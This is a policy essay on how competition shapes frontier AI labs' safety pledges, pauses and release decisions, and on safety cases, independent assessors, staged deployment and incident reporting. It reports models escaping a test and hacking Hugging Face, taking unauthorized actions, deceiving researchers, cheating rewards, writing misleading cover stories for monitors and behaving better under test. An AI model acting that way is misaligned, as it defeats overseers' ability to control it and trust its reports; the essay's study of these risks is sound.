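Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, the company's version of a system card, about three weeks later. It had promised governments in 2023 and 2024 that it would report publicly on its most capable models. Google called the first release experimental and said it had already tested the model for dangerous abilities. If so, the missing card did not affect the decision to release, and only the timing suggests competition. But the public was already using the model, and a company that can postpone its report by calling a release "experimental" can easily launch before outsiders can check the evidence.

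The best-documented release is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on sycophancy*, reports that the update had done well in standard tests and in A/B tests, which compare users who get an update with users who don't. Some expert testers, however, had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, so the company had to choose between good test results and the testers' impressions. It released the update, withdrew it within days, and later called the release "the wrong call".

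The account does not mention a rival, so this case does not meet the third condition. But it does show how commercial evidence can outweigh testers' concerns without anyone deciding to lower a standard. People often enjoy flattery, so the fact that users liked the update was not evidence against the testers' complaint. OpenAI has since said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, which would give future testers a score to cite.

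### Clauses about rivals

Some safety frameworks allow a company to relax its safeguards in response to a competitor's actions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced such a clause in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

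Almost any safeguard would satisfy that last condition if the rival had none. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met each condition, although outsiders could object if it announces an adjustment, as it has promised to do. The clause only permits an adjustment, so it is not evidence that OpenAI has ever made one.

Anthropic and Google addressed competitors' safeguards in their policies before OpenAI did. In October 2024, Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent protection, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Under Google's February 2025 framework, whether Google adopted some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

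The reasoning behind these clauses is that one company's restraint may do little to reduce total risk. This argument is fairly convincing for deliberate misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon will use the least protected model available. Once a rival has released a capable model without safeguards, a refusal from OpenAI's model mostly sends that person elsewhere.

The argument is much weaker for accidents and misalignment. Suppose a rival's model has a one-in-100 chance each year of causing a disaster on its own. A second model with the same chance would roughly double the total risk if the two fail independently. An aviation regulator would not accept a single-sensor design from Boeing on the grounds that Airbus already had one, because the second aircraft would endanger its own passengers. OpenAI's third condition could rule out a change for this reason, but only if the company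 counts the risk its own model adds.

#### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its promise to pause dangerous AI development. The earlier promise covered both further scaling and deployment, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The new version promises a delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. Anthropic decides whether its lead is significant, so the promise is firmest when a delay would least harm its competitive position.

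Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. According to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026), a spokeswoman told *Time* that government policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth while federal discussions of safety had made little headway. She said the change to the company's safety commitments had nothing to do with its dispute with the Pentagon.

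This case meets all three conditions without relying on anonymous sources. Anthropic had a criterion, removed it, and named competition as a reason. Its argument may still be correct, since pausing alone could give the lead to a less careful company. But every leading company can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, none of their promises to pause will hold when a race is close.

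It is harder to say whether the change has led to a riskier release. According to TBPN Digest, the new policy lets Anthropic release models it considers dangerous once competitors have released comparable ones, if the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve. The company also continued to hold models back. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* dates the weakened pledge and the withholding of its most powerful model to the same six months.

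### Revisions in both directions

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework removed some risks. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* criticizes the company for dropping persuasion and for no longer treating "unknown unknowns" as a threat category. OpenAI would instead revise the framework once a new danger became known. A year earlier, GPT-4o had reportedly exceeded OpenAI's standards on persuasion. No public record connects that result to the removal of persuasion, but a similar result would no longer count against a model under the revised framework.

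Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the framework does not say how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A company could keep every threshold unchanged and still relax its standard by accepting weaker evidence. The revision did add Safeguards Reports, which explain how OpenAI designs and checks strong protections.

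OpenAI tightened its practices in 2026, after its models broke out of an internal test in July and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use where a model can operate tools. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI presented full safety cases as a goal more than a rule, calling them an "aspirational north star".

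Anthropic also paired its weaker promise with new disclosures, including a "frontier safety roadmap". Its embedded evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, now have "employee-like access" to its models, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

Most of the additions concern what a company monitors, documents or reveals, while the cuts concern what it must do when a model is too dangerous. Competition may explain the difference, because a report takes staff time, whereas a company bound to pause could lose its lead. Disclosure still constrains companies somewhat, because a company that has published its reasons for a release will find it harder to defend a bad release.

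### What the companies held back in 2026

The strongest contrary evidence comes from the second half of 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It had found two incidents of its own, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set criteria, rather than wait for a set date, before returning to its old job.

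In mid-August, OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because of the model's hacking ability. Around the same time, Anthropic said its own most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both companies were preparing to go public, so each had a reason to look strong to investors. OpenAI accepted the slower schedule without waiting for Anthropic to do the same. The slowdown was short, as OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September.

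#### GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks it was given, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Insiders expected it to be much better at working without human help, the kind of ability that customers pay for.

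The company did refuse to release the model, and the word "quite" suggests that it nearly passed. A company under pressure will find it much easier to reject a model that fails badly than one that almost passes. Unlike with the GPT-4o update, warnings from inside the company stopped a product that was close to launch.

OpenAI may have given up less than it seems by shelving the model. GPT-6 Astra was only weeks old, and the company had released two more GPT-6 models the week before, so it had other new products to sell. It was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that heavy use of Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. This is all consistent with the safety explanation, but the refusal to release the model would be stronger evidence for it if OpenAI had been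 behind its rivals with nothing new to offer.

#### Anthropic's three delays

On November 30, Amodei described three separate measures at Anthropic, which some news reports ran together.

- The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the programs that screen for misuse.
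- It will try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the pretraining delay, and that the delay would give Anthropic time to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could extend the delay if its progress by January was too slow.

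The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much the delays would matter. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits, so every two or three weeks of delay would set the company back about one day. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

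The 14-day wait is a third as long but could matter more because it applies to each new AI model. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the group's forecasting model predicts that AI could fully automate that research about two weeks later than otherwise (the median estimate), and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment.

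Lifland's group wants a much longer slowdown, and its figures have wide uncertainty. Those figures also measure only when dangerous capabilities arrive, while Anthropic aimed to be better prepared for them. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Their work could reduce the risk even if the capabilities arrive almost on schedule. Taking people off the teams that build models may also slow the company more than the delay itself.

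Investors did not seem to punish Anthropic for the delay, as its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. But rumors had spread that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, which may have excited some buyers, so one morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. The company could also afford to wait. It had made its stock market debut 11 days earlier after raising $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

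#### Can competition strengthen safety?

Amodei believes that competition can spread responsible practices. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company adopts such a practice, job candidates and customers choose the company because of it, and rivals copy the practice to win them back. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and that a safety-minded company at the front has more influence but also speeds up the field.

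The pauses of summer 2026 are weak evidence that AI companies imitate each other's safeguards. Anthropic disclosed its pause after OpenAI had disclosed one, but both companies had just discovered that their models had taken unauthorized actions, which explains the pauses more simply. Better evidence would be a company adopting a burdensome safeguard soon after a rival did, without an incident of its own.

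OpenAI's leaders put more weight on agreement between companies. Sam Altman told staff in September that he wanted to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, though agreement might be difficult, Siddiqui reports. He also said publicly that the shift toward safety would have drawbacks but would be worth it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). In November, the company proposed shared safety standards. It reasoned that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground and that its own pause had hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The clauses about rivals use much the same reasoning, but here OpenAI uses it to ask for a common rule rather than an exemption.

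### What employees fear

Many Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubt that restraint will last. According to more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates, cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

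Reinforcement learning makes models more capable but better at earning rewards by cheating. Researchers also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If that is right, a company could follow its release process faithfully, see good test results and still approve a dangerous model.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed to its delayed pretraining.

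The number of sources makes the unease hard to dismiss, but the published account does not identify a test executives canceled or a threshold they moved. The account is evidence of what employees expect to happen under pressure, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that executives do not always give in to that pressure. Neither shows what would happen if a rival were about to take a decisive lead.

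Some employees and researchers have debated keeping the most powerful models inside the companies. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but the models would still be used where they can most speed up AI research. In August, Anthropic had no plans to release its "Model 2", but was using it and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, data generation and autonomous tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A company racing to build the next model may find it harder to accept a pause in internal use, which slows its research, than a pause in releases, which reduces its sales.

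## Which readiness practices would work for frontier AI?

Other fields rely on six practices that AI companies could adopt: acceptance criteria fixed before testing, safety cases, independent assessors who can refuse approval, limited operating domains with staged deployment, change control plans, and mandatory incident reports. Independent assessors and incident reports would transfer most easily, because neither depends on predicting everything a model might do. Fixed criteria and change control plans suit dangers that people can identify in advance. Safety cases are better at exposing weak reasoning than at proving a model safe. Limited operating domains are the hardest to apply, because companies market general-purpose models as able to do almost anything.

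### Acceptance criteria fixed before testing

The makers of the eye test IDx-DR set their pass marks before the trial, so they could not explain away a poor result. NASA loosened its rule for shuttle engines, but Feynman could show each step because there was a rule to compare against. A fixed criterion fails if someone puts the hazard in the wrong class, as Boeing did with MCAS.

An AI company could choose its tests, pass marks and statistical methods before it sees any results, and give a copy to an outside party. xAI has published numerical pass marks, though lenient ones. Anthropic specified its tests in advance until October 2024, then stopped, partly because its best tests changed too often.

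The IDx-DR researchers fixed their plan for a single trial. Because tests go out of date quickly, an AI company could register a new plan a few weeks before each evaluation. Staff could still run extra tests afterward, under a rule that an unplanned result may delay a release but cannot justify one.

Vague wording would defeat the purpose. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI mentions perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a way to track progress. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh on a brief opening proposal, but perplexity measures general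 ability rather than danger, and whoever interprets "sufficient" would decide whether a developer can proceed.

### Safety cases

Britain's Nimrod aircraft had a safety case before one caught fire in 2006. Waymo has a safety case too, and its cars still drove past stopped school buses. Accidents that safety cases prevented are harder to identify, because investigations usually begin only after something goes wrong.

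Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, warn that the main hazards of using them are complacency and confirmation bias. They find that people who apply safety cases to AI are often not skeptical enough. In their own version, Assurance 2.0, the smaller claims in an argument must guarantee the main one, so that any gap is visible. Reviewers record each doubt as a "defeater", which the developer must either refute or openly accept as a residual risk. The developer must also separate what a test measured from what it is supposed to show, and state the theory that connects them.

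#### A sketch for one claim

A company that claims its model does not materially help a novice make a biological weapon first has to define its terms. "The model" might mean one version, with its safeguards, used through the company's own service. A "novice" might be someone with basic technical training who has never handled dangerous organisms. "Materially" needs a number, such as raising the chance of success by more than a tenth, and a baseline, such as a novice with textbooks and a search engine. If the baseline included last year's models, a series of small increases could pass unnoticed.

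The company could argue that the model doesn't know enough to help, or that safeguards keep it from helping. Anthropic already treats Claude Opus 5.5 as able to help make known weapons, so for a model like that the company could only argue from safeguards. That argument might rest on five claims.

| Claim | Possible evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The company has identified the ways a novice might use the model | Analysis by biologists and weapons experts | A user splits a dangerous task into innocent questions |
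| Safeguards stop nearly all of these uses | Attacks by hired testers | Real attackers are more patient, or share their methods |
| Whatever gets through helps very little | A trial comparing novices with and without the model | The trial is too small, or its harmless tasks differ from the real one |
| The safeguards stay in place | Security audits and limits on changes | A thief copies the model's weights, or the company loosens its screening |
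| The company would notice a new attack in time | Monitoring and drills | The attacker needs only one session |

The second claim is harder to test than it looks because an attacker can keep trying. If hired testers make 3,000 independent attempts and none succeeds, the 3/*p* formula gives 95 percent confidence that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 gets through. But a user who tries 1,000 times against safeguards that fail once in 1,000 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A skilled attacker who learns from each failure would have a better chance, although the company might ban the account first.

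The testers have also measured only how often their own attacks fail, but the company needs to know how often other people's attacks will fail. Bloomfield and Rushby object that AI evaluation lacks theories to justify inferring one from the other. They write that testing a learned model only from the outside gives "very low confidence".

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues try to supply the missing step. Testers estimate how much effort getting around the safeguards takes, and a mathematical model then estimates how much that effort would discourage misuse. This makes the reasoning explicit, but the result depends on assumptions about would-be attackers, and there is little data on how soon they give up.

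Testing the third claim requires a large trial. Suppose 5 percent of novices can complete a practice task unaided. Researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a model doubles this rate to 10 percent. No ethical trial could use the real task, so they would also have to argue that success at the practice task predicts success at making the weapon.

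If the company is 95 percent confident in each of the five claims, its confidence that all five are true could be as low as 75 percent. In the worst case, no two claims would be false together, so the five doubts of 5 percent add up to 25 percent. A reader couldn't work this out from a summary that called each claim "very likely".

#### Can the argument be made stronger?

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer arguments from design to arguments from probability. For example, a civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough of the right material. This argument is more convincing than a calculation that such an explosion is unlikely. The nearest equivalent for a language model might be to leave dangerous biology out of its training data. The model might still work out the missing knowledge from general science or find it on the web, so this argument would be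 weaker than the one about the reactor.

The two engineers also recommend guards outside the model. As of 2024, none of the company or government frameworks they had examined mentioned guards or similar ways of designing the whole system for safety. The frameworks relied on testing and adjusting the model itself, which the engineers compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse". Anthropic now uses screening programs that partly address this criticism. But a guard is most useful when checking an answer is easier than producing it, and checking can be hard. A single question about growing bacteria may be harmless on its own, and the guard would need access to the user's earlier questions, perhaps asked from another account, to detect the danger.

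Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report has the form of a safety case, and OpenAI has called for such documents before training continues. Lifland's forecasting group thinks safety cases are currently the wrong basis for slowing AI down. Lifland expects disputes over whether to block a model, because the science of risk assessment is immature. A company under pressure could also write the case to fit a decision it has already made.

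These are good reasons not to treat a safety case as proof, but weaker reasons not to require one. Someone has to judge the risk anyway, and a written argument gives critics specific claims to challenge. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest commissioning "counter-cases" that argue the opposite. An AI company could pay an outside team to argue that its model does help novices, then publish both arguments with the dangerous details removed.

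The strength of the case required should also depend on how quickly people could detect a bad decision and whether they could reverse it. Nobody can undo the publication of a model's weights, so it needs a much stronger case than offering the model on the company's own servers.

### Independent assessors who can refuse

California's DMV stopped Waymo from driving on freeways in the state when the company had not stopped on its own. Assessors without that power or independence have done less well. The FAA relied on Boeing's employees to approve the 737 MAX. The Pentagon's test office could criticize a weapon but not block it, even before Hegseth cut its staff.

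For frontier AI, an assessor would need the same access as a company's own researchers, enough time to explore the model, and the authority to hold it back. Chinese authorities have a veto, but their tests mostly cover forbidden content. Anthropic's embedded evaluators have much of this access but no veto.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar weakness in a proposed framework for governing frontier AI. Developers would have to submit models to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release, but the center could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation missed a deadline. An understaffed center would miss deadlines and let models through unexamined. Requiring developers to wait for the evaluation would remove this loophole, but a slow agency could then delay useful products.

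Officials could also use a veto to punish a company they dislike. This worry is realistic in the United States, where the Pentagon and Anthropic have already fought over limits on military use. Fixed grounds for refusal, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would make abuse harder. If no outsider can refuse a release, the executives who profit from it make the final decision, and they could abuse that power too.

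### A limited operating domain and staged deployment

The FDA approved IDx-DR only for the kind of patients in its trial. Each Waymo approval also covers only certain locations and a certain fleet size, as Favarò and colleagues explain, so evidence gathered in one context doesn't automatically justify deployment in another. When a Waymo car drove into deep water, the company kept its fleet off similar roads before it had a permanent fix.

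A company can restrict a self-driving car to certain roads, but restricting a chatbot to certain subjects is difficult because users can disguise what they want. The company has more control over who uses the model and what the model can access. It could begin with vetted customers, then allow the public to ask questions, and only later let the model run code or spend money without supervision. Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos is a step in this direction.

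Each stage should have a criterion for moving to the next. Small stages may miss rare misuse. If one user in a million is looking for help with a weapon, a trial with 10,000 users has only about a 1 percent chance of including such a person. A trial of that size would still reveal common problems. The sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o update affected many ordinary conversations, so OpenAI might have caught it in such a trial if someone had been looking for it.

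### Change control plans

No leading AI company appears to have an equivalent of the FDA's change control plans, which someone outside the company approves in advance. Anthropic itself judged the change when it loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards.

A plan could have allowed the company to stop blocking harmless questions, provided that the model answered no more questions from a fixed dangerous set than before. It could also have required an outsider to keep those test questions secret from the company, so that it could not tune its screening to them. Changes that only tighten a safeguard could go ahead at once.

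Retraining a model to improve one behavior can alter others. Adding a camera to an eye test has much more predictable effects than a round of training on users' preferences. A change plan for frontier AI should therefore define permitted changes partly by their measured effects. It should include a wide set of tests and an automatic return to the previous version if any result falls outside its limits. A change that gives the model substantially new abilities would still need a full review. Few medical manufacturers have used such plans, so they remain lightly tested even for AI medical devices.

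### Mandatory incident reporting

Crash reports that NHTSA requires let an insurance institute check Waymo's safety claims independently. But reports prevent harm only if someone who reads them is willing to act. After the first 737 MAX crash was reported, the FAA let the fleet keep flying, and a second crash killed the passengers on another plane.

The EU and California already require reports of serious AI incidents, and New York will from January. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that these reports are meant to help identify and reduce systemic risks and to narrow the gap between what companies and officials know. It supports the European Commission's interpretation that cybersecurity breaches count as incidents, but that interpretation comes from guidelines that do not bind companies or courts.

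A detailed incident report could teach attackers a new method, so regulators could accept sensitive details in confidence and publish a summary. A company might also define an incident narrowly to avoid embarrassment. Regulators could punish concealment more heavily than the incident itself, but penalties as small as the ones Cruise paid would hardly deter a leading AI company.

The reports should include near misses and events inside the company, such as the escape of OpenAI's models from a test in July 2026. Companies should also report how much people use each model, because a count of AI incidents without usage figures would be as hard to interpret as a count of robotaxi crashes without mileage.

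### Obstacles that other fields seldom face

A general-purpose model has open-ended uses, so there is no single environment on which to base a hazard analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest borrowing from nuclear regulators, who require a plant to withstand a defined set of worst cases, such as the largest credible tsunami. For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby would add representative everyday uses, because a minor risk may become intolerable when millions of people face it. They concede that it may be difficult to list enough of what could go wrong with AI.

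Aviation's failure rates mostly describe parts that break at random, while AI safeguards must also withstand people who adapt to get around them. Once someone publishes a workaround, a safeguard that almost never failed can start failing routinely within a day. Military testers face adaptive enemies too, but an AI company that sells to the public also has to give its adversaries access to the product.

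Unlike an aircraft sensor, an AI model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested. The closest precedent is Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during official tests. Researchers noticed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. AI assessors could likewise compare a model's test results with samples of its real work, while protecting users' privacy.

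Companies could also avoid relying on the model's good behavior. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) describes testing a company's safeguards against versions of a model that try to steal data. If the safeguards stop those versions, the company does not need to know whether the ordinary version would try the same thing. The argument fails if the testers cannot get the model to use its full abilities.

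*Harm before release.* Unlike an airliner, which carries no passengers until it enters service, an AI model can do damage during training or internal use, as OpenAI's did when it hacked Hugging Face. Internal use is also growing. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. At a hearing transcribed in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister read from a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. A check done only at release comes too late for these risks.

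*Disasters with no base rate.* British regulators derived their limit for aircraft from a known accident rate, but there has been no AI catastrophe from which to calculate one. If the risk had been the same each year, the four years without a catastrophe since the launch of ChatGPT would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only an annual risk above about 53 percent. The risk has surely changed as models have improved, so the record is even weaker evidence. Assessors will have to rely on near misses and on arguments about how a disaster could happen.

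### Four ways to regulate

In June 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies face mandatory testing, as the makers of cars, airplanes and drugs do. He wrote that the release of a model that falls short should be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In the United States, airplanes and new drugs need approval before sale but cars do not, so his comparison covers two different systems.

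The difference matters most when an agency is slow or short of staff.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model? | What happens if officials do nothing? | Does it cover internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release, as at the FDA | A government agency | The model stays off the market | Only if the law treats internal use as a release |
| Amodei's November plan | The government, through a set procedure | The company can apparently proceed | Yes |
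| Britain's proposed compact | Nobody so far | The company can proceed | Not yet specified |
| Disclosure duties | Nobody | The company can proceed | Only as far as the reports do |

#### Approval on the FDA model

FDA approval puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. But the agency judges a device for an intended use, and a general-purpose model has too many uses to review. An AI agency could instead assess each model for a short list of catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* names four: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research.

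The pace of releases is another problem. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Fable 5.1, so a three-month review would leave several models waiting at once. An agency could quickly clear a model that resembled one already approved, as the FDA does with medical devices under 510(k), but it would need to do a full review every few models so that small changes between models did not add up unnoticed.

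#### Amodei's plan

Amodei's November 30 plan has five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organizations would test the model, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release.

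The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. This would give evaluators time to study the model before the company used it to develop a successor. Lifland estimates that applying the wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty. Someone would also have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable.

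Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and to leave companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees. Liability gives a company a reason to look for risks that the official tests don't cover, but liability alone is not enough, since no company could pay for the damage from a large enough catastrophe.

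#### Britain's compact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
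- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards for discussion. As announced, this compact would let experts check a developer's work but would not let anyone reject a model. Its advantage over any American law is that it could eventually cover companies in many countries.

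#### Lighter duties to disclose

Disclosure is the easiest of the four to pass into law, and California has already done so. It can also cover more than safety reports. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In their example, a company devotes 64 percent of its computing power to making its models more capable. They would then cap that share, and they roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive speedup in AI progress by a year. An auditor can measure computing power more easily than danger. But the cap would apply equally to careful and careless companies, so it would give them more time for safety work without showing that any model is safe.

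Anthropic supported the state disclosure laws but now argues that transparency alone is not enough. Experience in other fields supports this. Waymo published its data, but its cars still entered closed freeway lanes.

### Who would write the rules, and who could enforce them?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. He argued that large labs can afford the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models cannot (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

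A size threshold would address much of this. Anthropic's June proposal covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and only if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. Most startups would be exempt. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and modify. A threshold that protects startups will also exempt some models that could do harm, and it will need revising as developers learn to achieve more with less computing power.

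Supporters of regulation also worry about regulatory capture. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks it is foolish to deny that regulation is needed but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. A size threshold does not address this concern. If the companies write the standards and train and pay the assessors, the assessors may come to depend on the industry, as the FAA came to depend on Boeing. Public funding would help, as would a ban on assessors moving straight to jobs at labs.

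Government assessors might not be competent enough, since AI companies can pay far more for the same experts. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier labs, so a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The government would need only one good team to assess five companies, which is achievable.

Better staffing would solve only part of the problem. According to Faisal, the leaders of the AI Security Institute wrote in the letter to Burnham that there is "no reliable evidence" that current techniques can ensure the safety of more capable systems. If so, even an expert assessor will often be unable to say whether a model is safe. The law would have to let the assessor refuse a model when the evidence of its safety is too weak, even without proof that it is dangerous. Lifland accepts that such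 decisions will be disputed but still prefers them to trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against benefits to themselves.

The remaining objection is that strict rules at home would let foreign rivals, above all China, take the lead. Amodei opposes a general pause partly for this reason, but he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. But it would not slow the research Chinese companies do on their own, so the American lead would probably still shrink.

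Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its promise to pause. A waiting period set by law would remove the domestic part of that problem because it would apply to all American companies at once. Foreign rivals would matter more as the delay grew longer, but a wait of 60 to 90 days could work without China's agreement. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and a delay of that length would probably require an international agreement.
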